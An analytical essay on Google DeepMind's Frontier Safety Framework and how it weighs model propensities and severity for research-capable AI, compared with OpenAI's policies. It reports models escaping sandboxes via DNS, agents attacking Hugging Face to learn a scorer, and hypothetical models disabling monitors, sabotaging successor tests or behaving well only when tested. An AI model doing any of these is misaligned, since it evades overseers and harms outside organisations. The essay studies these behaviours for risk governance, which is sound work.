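# Deciding whether residual AI risk is acceptable: weighing model propensities and severity at machine learning research capability levels

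## The decision and the ideas behind it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Companies that build the most capable AI models must decide whether this risk is acceptable before they release a model or start using it themselves. For many dangers, the decision depends on what outsiders might do with the model. The decision is different when the model is good at machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building and improving AI models, because such a model can help build its own successors and can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

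Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols that the company first published in May 2024 and revised as version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, sets out how Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a new model might make Google's researchers much faster. Engineers train it to follow instructions, restrict the systems it can reach, monitor its work and secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to run a copy). Someone with authority must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based on considerations such as how well the safeguards work, what the model tends to do and how severe related events are. No disasters of this kind have happened, so whoever decides has to reason from tests, smaller incidents and argument.

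### Capability, propensity and severity

A neighbour's dog can illustrate the basic terms. Capability is what the dog can do when it tries or is made to try, such as breaking a bone with its jaws or clearing the garden fence. Propensity is how readily it does such a thing in given conditions, stated as a rate where possible. For example, it might snap at two visitors in a hundred, and more often while eating. Severity is how much harm a bite does or could do, from a torn sleeve to a child in hospital.

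The three can vary independently. A terrier that snaps every week may be less of a worry than a mastiff that has never bitten anyone, because a single bite from the mastiff could kill. A hundred peaceful daytime visits are also weak evidence of how a dog will behave when a stranger climbs over the fence at night.

Suppose a model can switch off a program that monitors it, and does so in one of every ten thousand long coding tasks (an invented figure), mostly when the monitor blocks something the model is trying to do. Being able to switch off the monitor is a capability, and how often the model does it is a measure of its propensity. Severity depends on the consequences. For example, the company may lose an hour of logs, or it may miss a change to the data used to train its next model.

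Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, like the dog with no training, lead or fence. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the planned safeguards in place. Google DeepMind divides those safeguards into deployment mitigations, which act on a model in use, and security mitigations, which protect its weights against theft and unauthorized change. For ML R&D, deployment mitigations include alignment training (training meant to make the model behave as its developers intend), limits on what the model can access, monitoring with escalation to staff, and auditing. In the garden, the lead and the fence are deployment mitigations, and the padlock that keeps someone from stealing the dog is a security mitigation.

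A developer needs both weight security and deployment mitigations, because someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. For research-capable models, Google also intends security to stop the model from copying itself out. The policies of twelve developers include weight security and deployment mitigations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

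### The thresholds

Google applies its strictest scrutiny only to models that cross certain capability thresholds. The main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A CCL therefore describes inherent risk, and a model that reaches one can still pass if its safeguards reduce the residual risk enough.

Two CCLs concern ML R&D. A model reaches acceleration level 1 when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. Google does not give a number for "substantially". Because the definition describes something that has already happened, examining the model alone cannot establish whether it has reached the level. Google therefore allows itself to consider its own pace of research as well as test scores, reasoning that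 no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than Google does.

A model reaches automation level 1, a capability threshold, when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. "Any" most naturally means that the model must be able to replace each such team. A model that could do the work only at a hundred times the cost would not meet the definition.

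Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why Google has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The two would probably appear together, but either could raise some of the risks without the other. They also differ in what someone would gain by stealing the model weights. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would provide only part of the benefit, and it recommends stricter security for automation level 1.

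Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs, for a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. The TCL for ML R&D and misalignment is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both that, without additional mitigations, Google cannot rule out "the model significantly undermining human control". A model can therefore reach the level even if nobody has shown that it would undermine control. In October 2026, Google could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching this level, according to the company's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

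A TCL marks a risk that is lower than the severe risk at a CCL but still needs its own treatment. TCLs are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, which Google sets slightly before a CCL to warn that a model may soon reach it.

How to recognise the stealth TCL is less settled. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that it does not specify which evaluations would show that a model has reached the level, although this is arguably the most important TCL to get right. The objection is fair to the definition's wording, but Google does have relevant tests. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. At that time, the company had no explicit criteria for accepting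 risk based on such results because it considered the research too young. The April text has a process for accepting risk at the TCL but still no score that marks the threshold.

### From research capability to harm

Google DeepMind treats ML R&D capability as a cross-cutting risk factor, meaning that it can make several other dangers worse and, if badly managed, reduce society's overall ability to manage the risks of AI. The company says this could happen through misalignment, misuse and structural risks. A better training method hurts nobody by itself, so the link to harm is less obvious than for nerve agent instructions, which lead fairly directly to a weapon.

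Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended. It might lead to harm if, for example, researchers asked a model to write the code that tests the next model. If the first model had picked up a tendency to resist changes to its behaviour, it might quietly weaken one of the tests. A flawed successor would then pass, and the researchers, trusting the result, would give it more of the work, including more of the testing. Google DeepMind describes the general worry as dependence on untrusted systems, in which a highly capable assistant "could subtly subvert development", and separates three ways for a model to do severe damage: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. According to the company's analysis, a model would need only basic situational awareness to do this, but would have to be as stealthy as the best humans.

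A model with no special knowledge of chemistry or hacking can still increase the risk of misuse in both areas. For example, a well-funded criminal group could steal the model's weights, use it to help train another model that never refuses, and then ask the second model how to make a weapon. Google DeepMind warns that someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model at automation level 1 could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in the company's other CCLs.

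Structural risks arise when a technology changes the pace of events or the balance of power, and they can occur without theft or malfunction. For example, a company might automate most of its research and make advances in months that used to take years. It could then release a model with an ability nobody has prepared for while its own reviewers and government regulators are still assessing the previous model. Google DeepMind lists progress that outpaces oversight as one of its main threat models. It also lists the destabilizing effect of large differences in automation between companies or countries, which could concentrate economic power.

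Adding more human reviewers would only partly solve the problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI alongside humans to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. That helps with speed, but it brings back the question of trust, because the human overseers then need to trust the AI overseers.

Google does not quantify these paths. It could be more quantitative about cyber attacks, where its experts took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, broke each into phases, and estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI might automate. The ML R&D scenarios have no such record of past cases. Google DeepMind calls them abstract, uncertain and novel, and says it set the two CCLs where its research, taken as a whole, suggested a meaningful need for stronger mitigations. The thresholds are therefore expert judgements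 about when to start worrying in earnest, and a model just below one has no calculated margin of safety.

### Why the model's own tendencies matter more here

When the danger is a chemical weapon, the harm starts with a person who wants to cause it and gets knowledge from the model. An assessor can ask how many such people there are, how often they try and how often they get past the model's refusals. Past attempts at misuse are useful evidence on all three questions.

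Misalignment can cause harm without an attacker. If a researcher wants only a faster training run and harm follows, the harm comes from what the model did. The assessor therefore asks in which circumstances the model acts against its instructions, and how often, instead of asking about attackers. The model's propensity to do so plays part of the role that an attacker's intentions play in assessing other risks.

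Other developers make a similar distinction between a model's own behavior and its misuse by people. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contrasts a hypothetical terrorist group, which would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, with a hypothetical rogue AI that steals its own weights. It treats "concerning propensities" as a separate category from the potential for abuse and dual-use capabilities. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covers only threats that arise largely from a model's own actions and excludes those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

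Considering a model's propensities instead of an attacker's intentions changes the assessment. Attackers differ from one another, and most are incompetent or give up, but copies of a model share their dispositions. If a company runs ten thousand copies, any bad tendency the model has is present in all of them. The safeguards must also hold against the model itself. Google DeepMind's example of good evidence is tests suggesting that neither outside attackers nor "the model in question" are at all likely to circumvent the safeguards.

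A developer can, however, change a model's tendencies through training, which it cannot do with a terrorist's wishes. Alignment training is one of the deployment mitigations, and a low rate of bad behaviour in the trained model is its result. An assessor who credits the training as an effective safeguard and then credits the low rate as a separate reassurance is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

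Propensity also matters when a model is used inside the company. Weapons misuse is mainly a risk from outside users, and Google considers its ordinary staff controls sufficient to address misuse by insiders. But a misaligned research model can cause harm within the laboratory that built it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that models at the ML R&D levels have the potential for "undirected action" and are likely to become part of AI development. Google therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. In the current framework, high-risk internal deployment means use by Google's employees that could enable severe threats, such as automating ML R&D or building internal security infrastructure.

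Showing that a model behaves well addresses only part of the risk that the CCLs cover. Evidence about propensities bears most directly on misalignment, somewhat on misuse (a model that readily complies with harmful requests is easier to abuse) and hardly at all on structural risk. A perfectly obedient model would still be very useful for research to anyone who stole it, and even honest users could use it to speed up progress beyond the pace at which institutions can respond.

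### The order of the process

Google DeepMind arranges its risk management in five steps:

1. In risk identification, Google works out which harms its models could cause, which of these could be significant or severe, and by what scenarios they would come about.
2. In the inherent risk assessment, it tests the model's capabilities against the CCLs and TCLs to learn what the model could contribute to those scenarios without safeguards.
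3. In risk mitigation, it applies security and deployment mitigations suited to the thresholds that the model has reached or is approaching.
4. In the residual risk assessment, it examines how well those mitigations work and how much risk they leave, and for a model at a CCL it adds a safety case, an argument open to assessment that the severe risks have come down to an acceptable level.
5. In the risk acceptance determination, it decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for further development or deployment.

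Google goes through these steps as appropriate on different versions of a model, both before and after deployment. It may return to the second step when a new version has materially greater capabilities, and it may revise the residual risk assessment after incidents in use. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

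## What Google's rule requires for development and for deployment

In the last of the five steps, the risk acceptance determination, Google DeepMind accepts a model for further development and deployment if it has reached no TCL or CCL, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. A model that has reached either ML R&D CCL must meet two conditions, one on deployment mitigations and one on security.

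To meet the deployment condition, Google must judge that the deployment mitigations have reduced the residual risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. It bases this judgement on considerations such as how effective the mitigations are and "information pertaining to model propensities and the severity of related events". The condition applies to external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but not to further development.

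The security condition applies to all three activities, and Google can meet it in any of three ways. It can protect the weights to the level it recommends for the CCL, which is level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It can also judge that its existing protection is adequate, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

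The table shows which conditions apply to which activity. It includes the misuse CCLs (for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation) for comparison.

| Condition | Further development | High-risk internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML R&D CCL: deployment mitigations leave an acceptable risk of severe harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| ML R&D CCL: a safety case supports that judgement | No | Yes | Yes |
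| ML R&D CCL: weight security is adequate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth TCL: deployment mitigations leave an acceptable risk of significant harm, or the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous propensities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth TCL: weight security is adequate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse CCL: deployment mitigations leave an acceptable risk of severe harm | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse CCL: weight security is adequate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

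If a model reaches automation level 1 during training, Google may continue training it as long as the weights are secure enough, whatever tests show about the model's tendencies. Google must also judge the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable before letting its researchers use the model to run experiments for its successor, or selling access to customers. Employees using the model only to summarise meetings would not normally trigger this deployment condition, because that use could hardly enable a severe threat.

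Under the rule, Google will accept a model if certain conditions are met, which strictly speaking does not rule out accepting it on other grounds. A separate provision closes this gap for deployment by allowing external and high-risk internal deployments only after the responsible body inside Google has found the residual risk acceptable. No similar provision covers the security condition on further development, although the natural reading is that Google must meet it.

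### What counts in judging a deployment

Google lists different factors for ML R&D and for misuse. For misuse, the summary of the rule lists the effectiveness of mitigations, the scope of the deployment, the capabilities and mitigations of other public models, and the historical incidence and severity of related events. The ML R&D summary omits deployment scope and other public models, and adds model propensities.

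Section 3.1.2 of Google's framework, which details the process for ML R&D, lists factors that the risk assessment "could take into account". One is the scope of the deployment, which the summary leaves out. As with misuse, the framework notes that small private deployments may pose much less risk than large or public ones, so Google might judge a trial with ten trusted researchers differently from a public release. The section also lists the chance that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, and the likelihood and consequences of someone or something disabling the mitigations. Because the wording is "could", Google has not committed to considering any particular one of these factors.

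Section 3.1.2 does not repeat the comparison with other public models, with good reason. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, one more such model adds little danger. But a misaligned model that sabotages research at Google does the same damage whatever rivals have released. The comparison would make more sense for misuse within ML R&D risk, such as a customer using the model to build a dangerous one, and the list's open wording would allow it there.

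The security condition still allows the comparison, so Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. The argument is that strong security achieves little when a thief can get an equivalent model elsewhere. That holds if the equivalent model is already public. It is much weaker if the equivalent is a rival's poorly secured, unreleased model, because poorly securing a second model gives thieves another target.

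The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's corresponding policy, sets tighter limits on this kind of reasoning. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in response to a rival only after rigorously confirming that the rival has released or developed a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google's acceptance rule allows Google to match a rival's level of protection and does not require an announcement.

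Google also says it will regard deployment mitigations as adequate when the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment to an acceptable level. This test covers only likelihood, so severity has to be accounted for when choosing what likelihood is acceptable. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance may be acceptable if the harm is a lost day of work but not if it is a corrupted successor model.

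### Two readings of "severity of related events"

The phrase "severity of related events" can mean the harm that incidents have already caused or the harm that similar events could cause. If a model has twice switched off its monitor and the company lost only an hour of logs each time, the past harm is low, but the possible harm may still be high because the same act could hide a change to the next model's training data.

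The fuller wording in section 3.1.2 gives some support to both readings. The relevant factor is "Model propensity for, historical incidence of and severity of related events", and Google then calls these three things "such data". Data about severity normally come from events that have happened, in tests or in use. The misuse rule also supports the reading based on past harm, since "historical" there most naturally describes both incidence and severity. But in the ML R&D wording "historical" describes only incidence, and a model can have a propensity for something it has not yet done outside a test.

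In Google's example, such data may suggest a high likelihood of misalignment or misuse, which requires stronger mitigations, or a low likelihood, which allows weaker ones. The example covers how likely the harm is but not how severe it would be, so it does not settle the matter.

Past harm fits the wording slightly better, but it cannot be the only kind of severity that counts. The same list includes the likelihood and consequences of misuse or misalignment, which include harm that has not happened yet. Google also wants mitigations to be proportionate to the "expected impact of a model's risk", which nobody can estimate from past damage alone when no disaster has occurred. An assessment that reported only lost logs would therefore be incomplete on either reading of the phrase, because it would also need to estimate what the same behaviour could do in the proposed deployment.

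### The second route at the Tracked Capability Level

At the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, Google can accept a model on either of two grounds. The first, which also applies at a CCL, is a finding that the deployment mitigations have made the residual risk acceptable, though the harm in question at the TCL is significant instead of severe. The second, which is not available at a CCL, is a finding that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that a material risk of significant harm through misalignment would require. A model accepted on this second ground does not need effective deployment mitigations, but the security condition still applies.

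The rule for the ML R&D CCLs has no such alternative. Good evidence about propensities can justify weaker mitigations there, but the test is still whether the mitigations have reduced the risk enough. This fits the wider range of dangers at a CCL, which includes misuse and structural risks, while that alternative deals only with misalignment.

The requirements at the TCL and the CCL may differ less in practice than they appear to, because Google counts alignment training as a deployment mitigation. At a CCL, it could argue that the training has worked and that little else is necessary. It would have to make that argument in a safety case, which the TCL does not require. At both levels, Google's responsible body must review the residual risk before an external or high-risk internal deployment.

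Google gives no figure for "very unlikely" and does not specify which tests would support such a finding. The finding is also harder to support at the TCL, because a model with enough situational awareness to reach that level is more likely to notice a test and behave well during it. The route is safest when there is strong evidence that the model behaved well in many settings, including ones where it had no sign of being tested.

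Google also commits to periodically assessing misalignment risk for any model at the TCL, including models that have passed by this route. These assessments cover high-risk internal deployments. If Google finds the risk from internal deployment unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers or acts.

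### How the wording changed

Propensities are a fairly recent addition to the rule. In version 1.0, of May 2024, Google DeepMind treated ML R&D as a misuse risk and left misaligned AI for future work. At one of its deployment mitigation levels, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) was to check the safeguards before deployment, and the aim was to keep the number of incidents below a limit set in advance. No later version has a measurable target like this.

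Version 2.0, of February 2025, still did not include propensities in its deployment test. Google DeepMind required a safety case for each CCL, which would consider factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and required review only before general public release. In a separate section on deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems that purposefully undermine human control, Google recommended safety cases that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". An assessor who makes that assumption does not need to measure the model's propensities.

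In version 3.0 (September 2025), Google DeepMind separated ML R&D from misuse and added propensities to the acceptance rule. The wording was loose, since Google would accept a model "if, for example," it met the two conditions, which made them illustrations of how a model might pass. The deployment condition was also circular, because Google had to decide whether mitigations had brought the risk to an "appropriate level proportionate to the risk" partly by considering whether they had reduced it to an acceptable level.

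Version 3.1 is tighter because Google DeepMind removed "for example", so the conditions are no longer illustrations. It also replaced the circular consideration with the effectiveness of the mitigations, which tests can at least partly establish. The rule still doesn't define "acceptable" or attach a number to it, so two careful assessors with the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

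Google also replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment. The old wording would have covered a company-wide meeting assistant but might have missed three engineers letting a model rebuild the access controls on a training cluster. The new wording covers this case because Google gives building internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk use.

The change is mostly an improvement, but it could miss widespread use in which no single task looks dangerous. If thousands of engineers each use a model for routine coding, together they may produce the substantial acceleration that defines acceleration level 1. Google's definition covers uses with "the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", which could include this case if Google reads it that way.

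The definition of the acceleration level changed too. In version 2.0, a model reached the corresponding level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, the definition has covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and it no longer includes the example. A model must therefore do a good deal of AI research before it meets the definition, so the CCL's deployment condition may apply too late to cover the first high-risk internal use. Alert thresholds reduce this problem by allowing Google to prepare and apply mitigations early. A model with enough stealth and situational awareness to reach the TCL can also come under the rule sooner.

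### Whether further development should be exempt

Google's framework has distinguished between development and deployment since version 1.0. In that version, Google wanted security in place before a model reached a CCL, and deployment mitigations in place before it deployed such a model. It also wrote that if mitigations were not ready in time, it would put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. In version 2.0, these became steps that a response plan "may involve". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention putting development on hold, although failing to meet the security condition would presumably still have that effect.

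There is a sensible argument for the exemption. If Google had to show that a model's tendencies were acceptable before training it further, a bad result could prevent the training meant to correct them. A model that stays in a closed training environment also has fewer opportunities to do harm than one that works on company systems.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper Google cited in version 2.0, takes a broader view, proposing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards as development.

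Much of the training of advanced models is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The tasks can involve running code and using tools, so a model may take thousands of real actions before anyone deploys it. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

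OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities. During this period, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research environments and extended its monitoring, which increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

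A longer list of safeguards did not prevent the next incident. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to bypass its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The model was not on sale or doing ordinary work for employees, so the activity would most naturally count as further development under Google's terms.

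On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal that goes directly against the exemption. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

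The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if that rate exceeded a limit. They would have models from the current run attack the training environment to find gaps in it, and keep records of the models' actions in storage that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines apply to RL training, not to internal or external deployment. They therefore cover the stage at which Google's deployment condition does not apply. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that an urgent safety alert would pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledged it in time.

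By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The company trains frontier models without live internet access. Because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, it depends more at that stage on monitoring and on sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach).

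This suggests an answer to the argument for Google's exemption. A developer can require containment and monitoring for continued training without first proving that the model has good tendencies. Training to correct bad behaviour could then continue inside a secure environment, and the developer would have a reason to stop if containment failed.

OpenAI's formal policy was already stricter than Google's at the top of the scale. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. The Critical level for self-improvement includes fully automated AI research, which is close to Google's automation level 1. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the lower High level, however, the only safeguards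 specific to self-improvement are security controls, much as in Google's rule for development.

OpenAI's pauses both followed incidents, so they show that training can threaten outsiders and that a large developer can stop for a time, but not that safety documentation would have prevented either incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws, covers models that it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in binding its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. But other developers have slowed training too, and not always after an incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*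 (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incidents.

Google's security condition fills only part of the gap. It protects a model's weights, but a model can attack another company's servers while its weights stay where they are. Some of the security measures Google recommends, such as processing untrusted inputs in sandboxes, would help contain a model in training, but the condition does not require Google to show that they would.

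Google's best reply is that its rule covers the internal uses that matter most. Google names automating ML R&D as an example of high-risk internal deployment. Its framework also counts any checkpoint (a saved version of a model, including one from partway through training) as a "model". If researchers let a half-trained model write code for its successor, they are deploying it, and Google must first judge the risk in light of the model's propensities and the severity of related events. On this view, the exemption covers only training a model further, and the rule applies once the model is used for real work.

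The reply is a good one for the sabotage scenarios that Google worries about most, but the boundary between training and work remains unclear. Google does not define "further development", and it defines an internal deployment as a model release restricted to employees for their use. An RL run in which a model operates real tools may not count as a release. Using one model to grade answers or generate data for another model's training may not count either, although a flaw could easily spread to a successor this way. OpenAI's proposal addresses the latter case by having developers track such uses, so that they can remove the effects if the first model turns out to be misaligned.

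The timing is also uncertain. Google commits to a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first external deployment, but employees may use the model for months before then. Google runs lighter checks on versions of a model as they finish post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills, and it may run its early warning tests more often if progress is fast. But the framework does not require the full assessment before high-risk internal use begins. Google could remove most of the doubt by adding that requirement and stating whether a training run with access to real tools counts as high-risk internal deployment.

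## Judging how severe the possible events are

Google publishes no procedure for grading severity, so an assessor has to supply one. The assessor can list the events that a research-capable model could cause, work out the harm that would follow from each, and grade that harm by its scale, reversibility, speed and spread.

The list should contain events that someone could observe and date. "Loss of control" is too vague to grade, but "the model switches off its monitor during a training run" is specific enough. The routes to severe damage that Google DeepMind describes (sabotage of code, research and decisions) are a good start. An assessor should add theft of the weights, break-ins at other organisations, and research that moves faster than people can review it.

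Tracing an event means following its consequences until someone is worse off. The disabled monitor, for example, might allow a hidden change to training data, which could produce a flawed successor and harm people who rely on it for something important.

Scale is the number of people hurt or the value of what they lose. Reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Speed is the time between the first sign of trouble and the full harm, which is also the time available to step in. Spread is how far the harm travels from the system where it began.

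Google DeepMind uses considerations similar to these four measures when it recommends security levels for model weights, though it does not list the measures themselves. It argues against costly security for manipulative models partly because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios". It wants stronger security at acceleration level 1 partly because a theft could have "long-lasting consequences".

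For four invented events, the grades might look like this:

| Event | Path to harm | Scale | Reversibility | Speed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company to finish a task | Data loss, repair costs, misuse of stolen passwords | Usually one company and its customers | Partial: the company can change passwords but cannot recall leaked data | Hours or days | Wide if the company supplies software to others |
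| A model weakens a test meant for its successor | A flawed successor passes and gets more access | Unknown until people use the successor | Easy before the successor is in use, hard afterwards | Weeks or months | Every later model that depends on the test |
| Criminals steal a model at automation level 1 | They train stronger models without safeguards | Possibly very large | None: nobody can recall the copies | Months | Worldwide |
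| Research outpaces review | Staff use models that nobody has finished assessing | Indirect | Good while the company is willing to slow down | Months, with no clear first sign | Rivals that speed up to keep pace |

The grades should stay separate. If an assessor added them into one score, a break-in that a company repairs in a week could score the same as a theft that nobody can undo.

### Where "significant" ends and "severe" begins

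Google's thresholds depend on the difference between "significant" harm, at a TCL, and "severe" harm, at a CCL, but Google gives no figure to separate them. The problem is clearest for chemical and biological weapons, where the two thresholds differ only in those words, as the GovAI reviewer complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The ML R&D thresholds also describe different capabilities, which makes the problem less obvious but doesn't solve it.

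The missing line affects decisions because the deployment condition at an ML R&D CCL concerns only severe harm. If Google's assessors grade an event as significant rather than severe, it does not count towards that condition, although it would count if the model had also reached the stealth TCL.

California has put figures into law. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Property damage or loss above $1 billion also qualifies. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

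- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators later halved it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, suggests a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths, or the equivalent of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall far short of METR's threshold.

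Google could use California's figures as a floor and count anything above them as severe. The law almost certainly requires it to assess catastrophic risk anyway, including the risk from internal use of its models. Google would still have to decide whether smaller events are severe, but it could not treat a billion-dollar loss as merely significant.

### Why faster AI progress is hard to grade

Deaths and financial losses are good measures of how severe a weapon or cyberattack is, but poor measures of the harm that Google associates with ML R&D, a reduction in "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". If a company automates its research and then deploys three models before anyone has finished reviewing them, nobody has died and there is no single incident to count. If the third model later helps someone make a weapon, a count of deaths will attribute them to that model and not to the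 research system that made it possible.

Suppose a safety review takes six weeks. A company that produces a new model every six months can finish each review long before the next model is ready. If automated research cuts that interval to four weeks, the company will always have a newer model before it finishes reviewing the last one, and the findings will arrive too late even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

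The harm depends on how fast AI research moves relative to safety work, which the same research system might also speed up. METR's template describes the danger as automated research that "could outpace safety and alignment measures". If review also fell from six weeks to one, the company in the example would be better protected than before.

An assessor can therefore grade the loss of oversight directly. Useful measures include how many models are in use before their reviews finish, how many later models depend on a suspect test or dataset, and how long the company would need to return to an earlier version. The assessor can then name the later harms that this loss would make more likely, such as an undetected ability to help with weapons, and apply California's figures to those harms. This is less tidy than estimating a death toll, but forecasting deaths several models ahead would mostly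 be guesswork.

### What three incidents in 2026 did and could have done

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests of hacking ability. These incidents are useful evidence about "related events" because in each one a model did something to outsiders that nobody intended. However, none of the models was doing ML R&D at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that they use in their products.

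OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July, its agents (copies of models working through tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

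According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents ran code on 41 of the production workers (server processes) that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The outside investigators did not check the extent of the damage because it was not part of their remit, according to a shorter post with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

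The incident could have been much worse. The agents had the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers. An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have deleted data or, if the access reached far enough, altered models that other developers download. The harm could then have spread to companies that had never dealt with OpenAI.

Hugging Face's own security team did most to limit the harm. It detected and stopped the intrusion, and had already revoked the credentials that OpenAI later asked it to revoke, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The agents' narrow aim also helped. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the incident, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Chance may also have played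 a part, since many agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

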